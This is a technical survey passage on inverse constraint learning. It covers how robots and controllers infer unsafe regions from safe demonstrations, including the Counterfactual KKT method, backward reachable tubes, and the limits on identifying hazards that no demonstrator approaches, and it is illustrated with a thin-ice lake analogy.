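Dead ends are one place where the method can depart from the lemma. In practice, Zhang and colleagues estimate V\* from the rewards that demonstrators went on to collect. Those rewards are all finite, so the estimate is never minus infinity. A sequence that has broken no rule yet, but is bound to break one soon, can therefore pass the test and count as unsafe.

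The method also labels states more coarsely than the lemma justifies. The lemma establishes only that at least one step in the sequence is forbidden, but the method pushes up the average value over all 24 steps. In a simulated hopping robot, only about 75 per cent of the states in the selected sequences broke the constraint, and the method trained on the rest as dangerous even though they were harmless.

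### What the demonstrations add

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe what must be true of the best permitted choice. If a small change to that choice would earn more reward, a constraint must rule it out. For example, if a walker could shorten the walk by keeping slightly further left but never does, the edge of the forbidden area should be just to the left of the footprints. If no small change would shorten the walk, the footprints are no evidence of an edge nearby.

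Zhang and colleagues turn this into a penalty. At each demonstrated step, the slope of the constraint network should balance the slope of the reward, after accounting for how the robot moves. The exact conditions link all the steps of a trajectory, but training with them failed numerically on two robots and led to very poor rewards on the others, so they approximate by treating each step separately.

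To see what each half of the method contributes, they trained constraint networks with one half missing. One measure was how often a network gives a truly unsafe state a higher value than a safe one, where guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.778 with the imagined violations alone and 0.564 with the KKT penalty alone, although the penalty reached 0.976 on one robot. The full method scored 0.749.

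Imagined violations alone are not enough training for a network used to control a robot. A network trained only on them classed every step in the benchmark's second dataset as unsafe. When it was used to control a robot with a limit on how far back it could go, the robot never broke that limit but earned a reward of −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method. So the network can learn from imagined violations which states are more dangerous than others, but it needs the demonstrations to learn where danger starts.

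### Results in mazes and on robots

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in four simulated mazes with hazards of different shapes. They trained every method on about 30,000 safe steps and gave the competing methods another 7,000 steps that could include violations. To score a learned map, they divided the area marked unsafe on both the learned and the true map by the area marked unsafe on either. A perfect map scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425. SMODICE, an imitation method they adapted to produce a map, averaged 0.379.

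To compute these scores, Zhang and colleagues took each method's output and marked the 15 per cent of the grid with the highest values as unsafe, a cutoff that a real learner could not easily choose. This treats the methods equally, but it tests only whether they can rank positions by danger, not whether they can tell how much of the maze is dangerous. It also limits the highest possible score. If a hazard covered 10 per cent of the grid, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.67, because 15 per cent would still be marked unsafe.

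They then used the maps to plan routes. Robots with the Counterfactual KKT map spent between 4 and 9 per cent of their time steps inside a hazard, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with the ICSDICE map. Even with the true map, the figure reached 6 per cent in one maze because the controller cut corners.

The harder test used the five simulated robots. The table shows how many steps out of 1,000 broke the constraint, averaged over ten runs.

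| Robot | What the constraint forbids | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | Combined speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| BlockedHopper | Foot angle beyond 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Moving further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker_ls | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions range from 34.6 per cent for HalfCheetah to 96.8 per cent for Ant_ls. The results for the two ants show most clearly that the method can learn a useful limit from safe data. Walker_ls still broke its speed limit on more than 7 per cent of steps, which would be far too often if people's safety depended on the limit. Results also varied a lot between runs, especially for ICSDICE, whose average of 87.5 on Ant_ls has a standard deviation of 117.

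Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint network only on safe demonstrations, but they trained the robots' final policies on the second dataset, after the network had removed the steps it classed as unsafe. They did this to match how the competing methods work. The table therefore compares the constraints fairly, but none of its robots learned entirely from safe data.

### If only one number is missing

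When the learner knows what kind of limit applies but not its value, a companion method from Zhang and colleagues can estimate the value from one demonstration. The method uses the KKT conditions and a learned model of movement, and it needs no imagined violations. It recovered the exact size of an obstacle for a simulated quadcopter and estimated HalfCheetah's limit as −2.98, close to the true value of −3.0.

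In this test, BlockedAnt also had a limit on how far back it could go. The estimated limit was −2.05 instead of −3.0, which is safe but would keep the robot almost a full unit away from the real boundary. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint and extra data, estimated −3.99, which is dangerous because it would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

Zhang and colleagues link their error to a demonstration that fitted the KKT conditions poorly. The method has to allow everything the demonstrator did, so an estimate of −2.05 implies the robot never went much further back than that. A demonstrator that turns round early makes the boundary look closer than it is, just as walkers who stay well away from the thin ice make the patch look bigger.

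### What the method takes for granted

Counterfactual KKT depends on the slopes of a known reward, so the reward must have a slope at every point. The method therefore suits a robot rewarded for forward speed, but not a task that gives a reward only on arrival, where the slope is zero almost everywhere.

The method also takes the risk, mentioned earlier, of relying on its model of movement outside the data. Zhang and colleagues describe the altered sequences as lying near the demonstrations, but the noise used on the robots is large. Every action has to lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so more than six in ten altered actions end up at one of the two extremes. The model then has to predict 24 such steps in a row. It did this well enough on the five robots, as the earlier check against the true constraints showed, but those robots follow the same smooth physics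 on both sides of the limit. Thin ice can break, and a model fitted to walks on thick ice would predict that a walker on the thin patch keeps going. This error is harmless, or even helpful, for finding the hazard, since the method only has to detect that the route would have earned more reward. But if the ground beyond the footprints were merely slow, such as deep snow, the model would predict a shortcut where there was none, and the method would label the snow as dangerous.

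Someone also has to set the balance between the different penalties, and Zhang and colleagues list its dependence on the environment as a limitation. With safe data alone, it is hard to see how a user would check the setting, because there are no known violations to test it on.

### Is a separate constraint necessary?

These methods all assume that a constraint is worth learning separately from the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older field, infers only a reward from behaviour. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning methods are enough to infer constraints.

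Hugessen and colleagues start from Kim and colleagues' game, in which the policy maximises r − λc. The multiplier λ and the cost c appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the objective unchanged. If the cost network can produce values of any size, it can learn the product directly, and there is no need to search for λ. The problem then reduces to finding a correction to a known reward. Hugessen and colleagues prove that this simpler problem has the same optimal value as the original whenever every positive multiple of an allowed cost is also allowed.

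The tests used five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most of which had a limit on their position. Robots trained with plain reward inference broke the limits less often than those trained with MECL, the standard method with a separate penalty, and collected about as much reward or more before the first violation. With some changes to stabilise the training, they also collected significantly more reward overall. The most helpful change kept the learned penalty close to zero wherever the demonstrators had been.

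Part of the advantage may come from the different algorithms the two methods used to train their policies. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not conclude that reward inference is always better. But their results make it hard to argue that the extra layer is needed to imitate a demonstrator safely in the same task.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward correction can fail when the task changes. A change in the rewards can outweigh the correction, as it can the penalty in the fresh-snow example, whereas a hard constraint still holds.

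Yue and colleagues also compared the two approaches in four small grid worlds. During training, the reward correction reached the demonstrator's performance sooner. The researchers then raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random step from 5 to 10 per cent. After these changes, the reward correction led to unsafe policies in all four worlds, while violations under the learned constraint fell to zero.

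The faster training of reward corrections has a theoretical explanation. A reward correction only has to make the demonstrator's actions the best available, while a constraint learner must also work out which untaken actions would have earned more reward, since only those need a ban. In Yue and colleagues' analysis, this extra step raises the upper bound on the number of samples by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9.

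The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues transfer the correction to a new task at a fixed size. Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned function as a constraint again on each new task and searching for a new penalty weight. In the snow example, the weight would increase until crossing the patch was no longer worthwhile, and the policy would stay safe. Hugessen and colleagues' main experiments do not test this, because they keep the task the same.

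It can work only if the correction marks the hazard. A bonus of 1.5 for taking the detour explains the walkers' behaviour as well as a penalty of 1.5 for crossing the patch, but it doesn't indicate where the ice is thin, and no weight placed on it can turn it into a ban. Hugessen and colleagues guard against this by discouraging negative costs and keeping costs near zero on demonstrated states. These restrictions make the learned cost much closer to a constraint than to an ordinary reward.

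The method in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization* (2023) first learns an overall reward, then separates out the part that the task does not explain and transfers only that part. In 6,000 simulated environments, where robots carried trays, wiped surfaces and followed walls, it succeeded more often in new situations than methods that learned only a reward or only a constraint.

The case for a separate, hard constraint is strong for a danger like thin ice, because no shortcut justifies the risk of falling in. The case is weaker for soft limits, which a policy may occasionally break. Such a policy can trade violations against each other, and Yue and colleagues show that a learned cost then loses its guarantee in a new environment too. It still works better than a reward correction when the rewards change, because a higher reward does not raise the limit on the cost.

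## What the learned danger region represents

The region a learner marks as dangerous can differ from the actual hazard, even when the demonstrators are perfect, the reward is correct and the algorithm has no faults. Depending on the method, the region can be a thin strip just inside the hazard's edge or an area that extends well beyond it.

### Proof stops at the rim

A theorem in Chou and colleagues' 2018 paper shows that if one step moves the system by at most Δx, the learner can use safe demonstrations to prove a state unsafe only if that state lies within Δx of the hazard's edge. The learner can infer only that some state on an untaken shorter route is unsafe, so it can identify which one only if it knows from other demonstrations that all the rest are safe. The step into the unsafe state therefore began at a safe state, so the unsafe state is at most Δx past the edge.

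Take a round pit with a radius of 5 m and walkers whose steps are at most 0.5 m long. The learner can prove danger only in the ring between 4.5 m and 5 m from the centre. The ring's share of the pit's area is

1 − (4.5/5)² = 0.19

Only 19 per cent of the pit can be proved dangerous, however many walks the newcomer watches. With steps of 0.1 m, that share falls to 4 per cent. In continuous time, with no gaps between steps, it falls to zero, because only the edge, which has no area, can be proved dangerous.

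The 19 per cent figure is too high for walkers who want the shortest path, who can reveal only about 2 per cent of the pit's area. To touch a point 0.5 m deep and no other unsafe point, a walker would have to step straight in and straight back out, which never shortens a walk. A shortcut with only one footprint in the pit has to stay close to the edge, and in a pit this size, two half-metre steps can reach a depth of about 5 cm at most. Chou and colleagues found a similar gap along long straight edges, where no shorter route has just one state inside the hazard.

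People would take the same paths around a ring of thin ice with solid ice in the middle as around a full disc of thin ice. Guessing that the middle is thin too, as most people would, relies on an assumption about shape. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* makes such assumptions explicit. If the learner knows that the hazard is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, it can infer that everything between two unsafe points is also unsafe. Proving that the whole rim is unsafe therefore proves that the middle is unsafe too.

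A learner that assumes the wrong shape for the hazard can produce a false proof that safe ground is dangerous. Suppose the hazard is L-shaped and the learner assumes a single rectangle. Once both ends of the L are known to be dangerous, the rectangle must also cover the safe corner between them, so the learner marks that corner as dangerous too. The 2019 method starts with few boxes and adds another only when no arrangement fits the data. In a test with a U-shaped hazard, it marked some safe ground as certainly unsafe while using two boxes, and corrected this when a third demonstration required three. The data alone can never show that the learner has enough boxes, because part of the hazard may not have affected any demonstration.

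### A region larger than the hazard

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, reach a seemingly opposite result. They find that when everything works, the constraint-learning game recovers a region that contains the whole hazard and often much more.

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and the states from which nothing can prevent the harm.

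A car that is driving towards a wall too wide to steer around, and that can brake at 8 m/s², needs v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. That is 25 m at 20 m/s and about 6 m at 10 m/s. A driver 15 m from the wall can therefore still avoid a crash at 10 m/s, but not at 20 m/s. The failure set contains only the states in which the car touches the wall, while the tube also contains every combination of speed v and distance d from the wall with d < v²/16.

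The tube depends on both where the hazard is and how the demonstrator moves. A walker on the lake can stop after any step, so a walker's tube is just the thin ice. A skater's tube also includes some of the solid ice in front of the thin ice, at speeds too high for the skater to stop or turn in time.

Formally, a state is outside the tube if some policy can keep the system out of the failure set forever, regardless of disturbances such as wind. Control engineers use the same idea to design safe controllers. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the task as identifying "sets from which the constraints remain satisfied for all future times".

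### Why the demonstrations fit both regions

Suppose one driver avoids only the failure set and another avoids the whole tube. Qadri and colleagues prove, in their Lemma 4.1, that the same policies are best for both drivers:

- A policy that never leads to failure never enters the tube, because failure is certain from there.
- A policy that never enters the tube never enters the failure set, because the tube contains it.

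The two rules therefore allow the same policies. Someone who watches only safe driving cannot tell whether the driver is trying to avoid hitting the wall or getting too close to stop in time.

A crash is certain from inside the tube only under the worst possible disturbance, so a demonstrator who enters it when disturbances are mild may get out again. A recording can also end after a crash has become inevitable but before it happens. In both cases, the demonstrations contain states from the tube, and the learner treats them as safe.

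The lemma shows that the two regions are indistinguishable, but not which of them an algorithm will return. Theorem 4.2 answers this for an idealised version of the game, in which both the demonstrator and the learner get a bonus for behaving randomly:

1. The learner starts with no constraint. Because of the bonus, its first policy visits every state with some probability.
2. The demonstrator never enters the tube but, also because of the bonus, visits every state outside it with some probability.
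3. The learner trains a classifier to tell its own states from the demonstrator's.

The best possible classifier gives each state s the cost

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

where ρ_L and ρ_E are the shares of time that the learner and the demonstrator spend in s. If the learner spends 2 per cent of its time in a state and the demonstrator spends 1 per cent, the cost is log 2, or about 0.7. Inside the tube ρ_E is zero, so the cost is infinite. The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the tube, after a single round.

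Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee that a demonstrator will visit every safe state. With several tasks the requirement is weaker, because only the combined demonstrations have to cover every safe state.

### Two cars and one obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The state was the car's position and heading. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5, while a sluggish version was limited to 0.7 for both. A disturbance, such as wind, could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

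The two tubes differ because the agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85, while the sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1. The wind can therefore blow the sluggish car into the obstacle from places where the agile car would back away.

The researchers trained demonstrators that knew where the obstacle was, and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' game for each version of the car. Separately, they computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million states. The solver starts with each state's distance from the obstacle, then works backwards in time to find how close the car will come if it steers as well as possible in the worst possible wind.

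The learned regions looked like the computed tubes, and the sluggish car's region was clearly larger than the other car's. But according to the caption of the accuracy chart, the scores compare the learned regions with the failure set, not the tubes, so the evidence for a match with the tubes is mainly visual. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrators rarely visited. More tasks would have helped, but each one requires training another policy.

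They suggest that earlier researchers took the learned region for the hazard because they usually worked with agile robots, for which the two nearly coincide. Zhang and colleagues' maze maps can't be used to tell which of the two was learned either. Zhang and colleagues scored the maps at zero speed, where the two coincide because a robot standing still outside an obstacle can stay there.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used a learned region to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trained a safety filter on the labels. A safety filter changes a controller's planned action only when the action would lead into danger, and then as little as possible. One of their systems was a pendulum balanced upright that had to stay within a narrow range of angles and speeds. The learned region included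 most of the states that were still within the range but bound to leave it, which is further evidence for the tube result.

| System | Collision rate with learned labels | Collision rate with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop anywhere | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The car cannot stop, so its filter has to act well before the car reaches the obstacle, and it usually did. The quadrotor's filter was much worse than one trained on true labels. Part of the gap came from a shortcut that Yang and Sibai used to speed up training. Without the shortcut, the rate was 9.3 per cent. They also chose each system's cut-off between safe and unsafe separately, and performance depended heavily on that choice.

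### Using the region with a different body

For a learner that moves exactly like the demonstrator, the tube is more useful than the failure set because it already includes the states where braking would come too late, so the learner doesn't have to work them out. Including these states is a problem when the learner moves differently, because braking may come too late in a different set of states.

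Suppose a lorry brakes at 4 metres per second squared, half as hard as the car, so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the demonstrator can stop instantly, the learned region is just the wall. The lorry can use that region safely if it computes its own tube around the wall. If it treats the region as a finished tube and looks only one step ahead, it will brake far too late.

Conversely, a car that learns from lorries keeps 50 m from the wall at a speed of 20, although 25 m would be enough. The car can't correct this by computing its own tube, because that can only enlarge the region. In a crowded space, the learned region may leave the car no permitted route to its goal.

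If the lorry learns from the car, it computes its own tube correctly. Qadri and colleagues expect overcaution here too, because the lorry would build a tube around something that is already a tube. This does not follow from their own assumptions, under which the more agile body's tube lies inside the less agile one's. At a speed of 20 and just over 50 m from the wall, the lorry can still stop. As it brakes, its remaining distance is always at least twice what the car would need to stop from the same speed, so it never enters the car's tube. The lorry can therefore avoid the car's tube from exactly the states in which it can avoid the wall, so both give it the same tube.

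The lorry becomes overcautious if it stores the car's tube as a fixed strip of road. It would then treat the last 25 m before the wall as forbidden at any speed and start braking 75 m away from the wall.

### Getting back to the hazard

Qadri and colleagues propose to recover the failure set by learning a region from each of several bodies and keeping only the states that all the regions share. Each true tube contains the failure set, so their intersection also contains it and may be much smaller than any single tube.

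However, intersecting the tubes achieves little if the bodies differ only in agility, because the tubes are nested and the intersection is the most agile body's tube. It helps more when the bodies have different strengths. If one vehicle brakes well but turns badly and another does the reverse, each can escape from some states that the other cannot, so the intersection is smaller than either tube.

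Intersecting imperfect learned regions removes a false alarm if any one region correctly marks that state as safe, but it also removes a real danger if any one region misses it. If three regions each miss a different 5 per cent of the hazard, their intersection misses 15 per cent. Intersecting also requires the bodies to share a failure set. Ice that holds a child may break under an adult, so including children among the demonstrators could remove a real hazard from an adult's map.

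Sometimes a single reaction is enough to locate the hazard. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that carry furniture together when only one of them knows about an obstacle. The others observe that robot's position, the action it planned and the action its safety filter allowed. The change in the action points directly away from the obstacle, so they can infer the obstacle's direction. They can infer its distance from the step the robot actually took, because the filter limits how fast the robot may approach the obstacle.

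Suppose the obstacle is a circle with a radius of 1 m, and the filter works with the squared distance to its centre minus the squared radius. This value may fall by at most half in one step. A robot plans to move 1.5 m straight ahead, but the filter allows only 0.764 m. If the centre was D metres away at the start, then

(D − 0.764)² − 1 = ½(D² − 1)

This gives D = 3, since the other solution would put the centre behind the robot. The observer has recovered the obstacle itself rather than a region around it, but to do so it needed to know the filter's rule, the obstacle's shape and size, and what the robot would otherwise have done. The newcomer on the lake knows roughly where people want to go, but not how close to thin ice they are willing to walk.

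Qadri and colleagues also suggest describing the constraint in terms that do not depend on the body. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) gives an example, using a cost learned from feedback while training a simple robot called Point. The researchers left out information about the robot itself, then used the cost to train Doggo, a robot with a different body, on the same task. Doggo's average cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained with the true cost. Because the feedback supplied information that safe-only data lacks, the test does not show that avoidance alone would produce a transferable cost.

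### How both results can be right

In the pit example, the learner can prove at most 19 per cent of the pit dangerous under Chou and colleagues' theorem, but under Qadri and colleagues' theorem it marks the entire pit as dangerous, and possibly some ground around it. The results differ because Chou and colleagues call a state unsafe only if every explanation that fits the demonstrations makes it unsafe, while Qadri and colleagues assume that the demonstrator visits every safe state, so any unvisited state must be dangerous.

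When the assumptions of both theorems hold, every state that Chou and colleagues' method proves unsafe is in the failure set, which is inside the tube. The method can never prove a state unsafe if failure is inevitable but has not yet happened, because the true failure set always remains a possible explanation and doesn't include that state.

How much a learner should infer from an area the demonstrators never entered therefore depends on how thoroughly they covered the safe areas. For Yang and Sibai's robot that could stop anywhere, the tube was identical to the obstacle. But most of the robot's demonstrations passed close to the obstacle, and the learned region also included open space further away.

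### Severity and cause

Neither region shows how bad the harm would be. Chou and colleagues give each cell a 0 or a 1, and in Qadri and colleagues' theory a state is either forbidden or allowed. The length of a detour gives only a lower limit on how bad the walker expects the harm to be. Someone who walks two extra minutes to avoid a patch expects something worse than a two-minute delay, but that could be a puddle or deep water. Even a fatal hazard may take only a couple of extra steps to avoid if it covers a small area.

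The regions do not show the cause either. Chou and colleagues came closest in an experiment with a robot that slips on steep slopes. They described each place by its slope instead of its position, and their method recovered the exact slope limit from one demonstration. Unlike a map of forbidden places, a slope limit also applies on other hills. However, the researchers had chosen slope as the relevant feature for the learner.

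People crossing the lake could take the same detour because of thin ice over a spring, a fresh pressure crack or a fishing club's ban. A week of hard frost might close the crack, but it would not lift the ban, and the ice over the spring could still be thin.

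## Dangers that nobody had reason to approach

Some hazards never cause a detour. Nobody walking to the huts has a reason to enter the north bay, so people would leave the same footprints whether the ice there was a metre or a centimetre thick.

### Two lakes with the same footprints

Imagine two lakes that differ only in the north bay, where the ice is solid on lake A and deadly on lake B. On both lakes the bay is so far off every sensible route that no walker would enter it. The newcomer is on one of these lakes and wants to know which. The footprints cannot settle this, for the following reasons:

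1. Walkers start from the same places, with the same probabilities, on both lakes.
2. At every square outside the bay, they choose each next step with the same probability on both lakes, because the ice in the bay does not affect which route is best.
3. Each of these steps leads to the same squares with the same probabilities, because the lakes are identical outside the bay.
4. The probability of a whole walk is the product of all these probabilities. It is therefore the same on both lakes, and it is zero for any walk that enters the bay.
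5. The same is true of any number of walks together, so the newcomer's data have the same distribution on both lakes.
6. Any method that turns the data into a verdict on the bay will therefore return "deadly" with the same probability q on both lakes. It is wrong with probability q on lake A and 1 − q on lake B.

The two error probabilities add up to 1, so every method is wrong at least half the time on one of the lakes, which is no better than tossing a coin. More walks do not help, because they only improve the newcomer's estimate of a distribution that is the same on both lakes.

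Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove a similar result about inferring rewards. Their example has three states and two actions, and the demonstrator always takes the first action. In one world, the second action leads to the same state as the first. In the other, it leads to a state where the next action earns 1 more. Under this reward, the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal in the first world and falls short by 1 in the second. Even infinitely many demonstrations cannot show which world is the real one, because the demonstrator never takes the second action. Similarly, the newcomer does not know whether a step into the bay leads to the next square or into the water.

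The argument fails if the hazard changes anyone's behaviour at all. If walkers sometimes got lost in fog, those on lake B might keep further away from the bay, and their footprints would show it. People who wander for no reason would also provide some evidence. If one walk in 1,000 would enter a harmless bay, then 1,000 walks with no entry favour lake B by a factor of 1/0.999^1000, or about 2.7. This evidence builds up slowly. For the unattractive route Y in the four-route example, the factor would reach 20 only after about 2,400 walks.

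The newcomer can still use other knowledge about the bay. If one bay in ten on similar lakes has thin ice, the probability of thin ice is 10 per cent both before and after the newcomer sees the footprints.

### Missing hazards or inventing them

A map that marks every square as safe or dangerous must label the bay too. Suppose 400 squares lie off every sensible route and four of them have thin ice. A learner that treats all 400 as safe misses the four hazards, while one that forbids every unvisited square catches them but wrongly marks the other 396 as dangerous.

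If a new hut opens across the bay, the first learner may walk onto thin ice trying to reach it, and the second cannot reach it. Kim and colleagues object to the second kind of caution in a method that only lets a learner mix behaviours it has seen, because the learner could do very badly on a new task.

In Kim and colleagues' own game, a policy that keeps some randomness (high entropy) pushes the learner towards inventing hazards. If such a policy spends an average of 0.02 steps per walk in the bay, a ban on the bay raises the constraint player's score by 0.02, whether or not the ice is thin. A policy that always takes the best route never enters the bay, so a ban would not raise the score.

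Kim and colleagues train the constraint network in a way that can turn this small gain into a full ban. They give states from the policy's walks a target of 1 and states from the demonstrations a target of −1, then minimise the squared error. The best output for a state that appears in both is the average of its targets, but for a state that only the policy visits it is 1, even if the policy goes there on only one walk in a thousand. With enough data, a flexible network would rate the bay and the patch as equally dangerous.

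A common remedy, according to Liu and colleagues, is to penalise the learner for the amount of cost it assigns. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per forbidden square. If banning a bay square gains at most 0.02, the ban is no longer worthwhile, but banning the patch still is, because an unconstrained policy would cross it on every walk. The penalty removes invented hazards from the bay, but it would remove real ones just as readily, because the calculation does not depend on the ice there.

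Methods that look only for higher-reward alternatives also get no evidence about places that nobody had reason to enter. Zhang and colleagues' method counts an imagined violation as evidence only if it would yield more reward than the demonstration, so a route through the bay never qualifies. Their neural network would still return a number for the bay, but that number would depend on how the network extrapolates from other places.

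### All the costs that fit

A learner could avoid choosing between these errors by keeping every cost function that fits the demonstrations. Yue and colleagues call a cost function feasible if the demonstrator's policy is the best one available under it. If the bay has 20 squares, each could be forbidden or allowed without changing anyone's best route to the huts, so 2^20 maps of the bay, more than a million, fit the footprints.

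However, what Yue and colleagues call the *feasible cost set* is much smaller, because it keeps only the cost functions with the fewest prohibitions. To find them, they calculate the advantage of each action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the demonstrator collects from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total for someone who takes action a once and then follows the demonstrator's policy. For a hard constraint, with costs that are never negative, the three kinds of action they distinguish get these costs:

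| Action in state s | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator takes it | Any | Zero |
| The demonstrator never takes it | Positive | Positive |
| The demonstrator never takes it | Zero or negative | Zero |

Suppose the detour scores 9, the straight route 10 and a route through the bay 4. The first step onto the straight route has an advantage of 1, so it must have a positive cost. The first step towards the bay has an advantage of −5, so its cost is zero.

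The set still contains infinitely many cost functions, because they can assign any positive number to the straight route. But they all forbid the same actions, so the set leaves no uncertainty about where the hazards are. That uncertainty is gone because Yue and colleagues asked for the fewest prohibitions, not because the data removed it.

They write that a route with less reward than the demonstrator's "suggests an absence of notable constraint-violating actions". This goes too far if they mean the route is safe, because the low reward already explains why nobody took it.

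The smallest set of prohibitions that is enough for the original task is not always enough for a new one. If a hut opens across the bay, the route through the bay might score 12 and the route around it 9. The old cost function is zero in the bay, so a planner that uses it will send the walker straight across.

### How many demonstrators would be enough?

If demonstrators have different goals, their routes cover more of the lake. Kim and colleagues state conditions under which this variety would reveal the entire cost function except its scale.

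Suppose each walker can tolerate at most 10 units of cold per walk. The newcomer knows this limit but not how many units a minute on the windy north side (n) or the sheltered south side (s) adds. One walker spends 2 minutes on the north side and 6 on the south, and another spends 4 and 2. If both would have stayed out longer without the limit, both must have used it up:

2n + 6s = 10

4n + 2s = 10

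The only solution is n = 2 and s = 1. Each walker gives one equation, so more unknowns require more walkers. A walker who went home early because he had caught enough fish would give only an upper limit on his total, which is much less informative than an equation.

Kim and colleagues' lemma requires as many demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, each behaving optimally for a different task. The constraint must prevent each of them from earning a higher reward. No demonstrator's behaviour may be a mixture of the others', because a mixture would add no new equation. Even the small five-by-five grid described earlier, which has 144 possible steps between neighbouring cells, would need 144 such demonstrators.

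The lemma also requires each demonstrator's pattern of behaviour to lie strictly inside the range of possible patterns. Every demonstrator must therefore sometimes take every available action, including the dangerous ones, which rules out data containing only safe behaviour. The condition can be met for a soft limit, such as one on cold. Under a ban on thin ice, however, every walker spends zero minutes on it, so the equation becomes 0 × cost = 0, which is true for any cost.

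*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) uses variety among demonstrators in a similar way for a different problem. Suppose we record a television whose channel changes from time to time. We cannot tell from one household's recording whether somebody is using a remote control or the set is faulty. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and the viewers differ only in how they use the remote, the difference must come from their actions.

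Schur proves that recordings of enough viewers with sufficiently different habits determine the hidden actions and their effects, though not the actions' names. The proof requires at least as many viewers as actions. But if no viewer presses a particular button, no recording shows its effect, and adding more viewers who also avoid it would not reveal it.

### Ten routes through a maze

Kim and colleagues tested how much learning from several tasks can help, using a simulated maze and the four-legged robot from their other experiments. The robot started at the top left or bottom left and had to reach one of ten cells in the right-hand column, so there were ten tasks. It could walk through the walls, but each step through one had a cost of 1. The demonstrators were trained programs that had access to this cost. The learner was given the goals but never interacted with the true walls.

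To draw the learned map, the researchers divided the maze into a 10×10 grid and averaged the constraint network's output over 100,000 points in each cell. If the average was above 0.5, they marked the cell as a wall.

A network that learned from one task produced so many false walls that the robot could not have completed more than half of the ten tasks. A network that learned from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze. Policies trained with this second network matched the demonstrators' reward and safety after one round, although the map of the walls took longer to become accurate.

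Training a separate network for each task and combining the ten maps did not work, whether the researchers averaged them or took the highest value in each cell. This could happen if a corridor lies on only one of the ten routes, because the other nine networks may all mark it as a wall. The average is then 0.9 and the maximum is 1, so both methods block the corridor. A single network trained on all the data also learns from the one demonstrator who used the corridor.

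The experiment shows that demonstrations of other tasks can establish that a place is safe when one task alone would leave it in doubt. It is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody had reason to approach, because every task crossed the maze from left to right, so many of the walls were probably in somebody's way. The researchers also tested the learner on the same ten tasks it had learned from. Even with several tasks, the method can treat open space as forbidden, as it did for Yang and Sibai's robot.

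Kim and colleagues also told their learner which task each demonstration belonged to, whereas someone reading footprints is not told where each walker was going. Shah and colleagues' method starts with unlabelled demonstrations and repeatedly sorts them into groups while estimating what the demonstrators in each group wanted.

### If new tasks resemble the old ones

Since full identification is out of reach, Kim and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee. They assume that every task, old or new, is an independent random draw from the same distribution. The number of tasks K that the learner needs to see is of the order of

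log(|F| / δ) × (2T)² / η²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T is the number of steps in a task, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and η is the accepted error. Halving η requires four times as many tasks. Adding more candidate constraints is much cheaper, because only their logarithm matters.

With enough tasks, at least one of the learned constraints leads to policies that are nearly as good as the demonstrators' on new tasks. On average, their extra cost is at most (ε + 3η)T and their reward is at most 2ηT below the demonstrators', where ε is the constraint player's shortfall from the earlier theorem. The proof also assumes that the demonstrators are safe on average and that every candidate constraint leaves at least one permitted policy.

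The guarantee limits the average cost over all tasks, so it can hold even for a learner that goes through the ice every time a certain rare task comes up. With η = 0.01, it allows an extra cost of 0.03T even if training is perfect. Suppose the policy breaks the constraint at every step in one task in 1,000. This adds a cost of T on that task but raises the average by only 0.001T, well within the allowance.

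The learner may never see anyone detour around a hazard that nobody had reason to approach. If the hazard lies on the best route in a share p of tasks, n independently chosen tasks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The table gives this probability for different values of p.

| Hazard lies on the best route in | Chance that 1,000 tasks miss it | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of one detour |
|---|---|---|
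| 1 task in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the learner needs about 3/p tasks. This assumes that every demonstrator who would otherwise cross the hazard knows about it and goes around it. The tasks must also be independent, so a thousand walks by one man to the same hut do not count as a thousand tasks.

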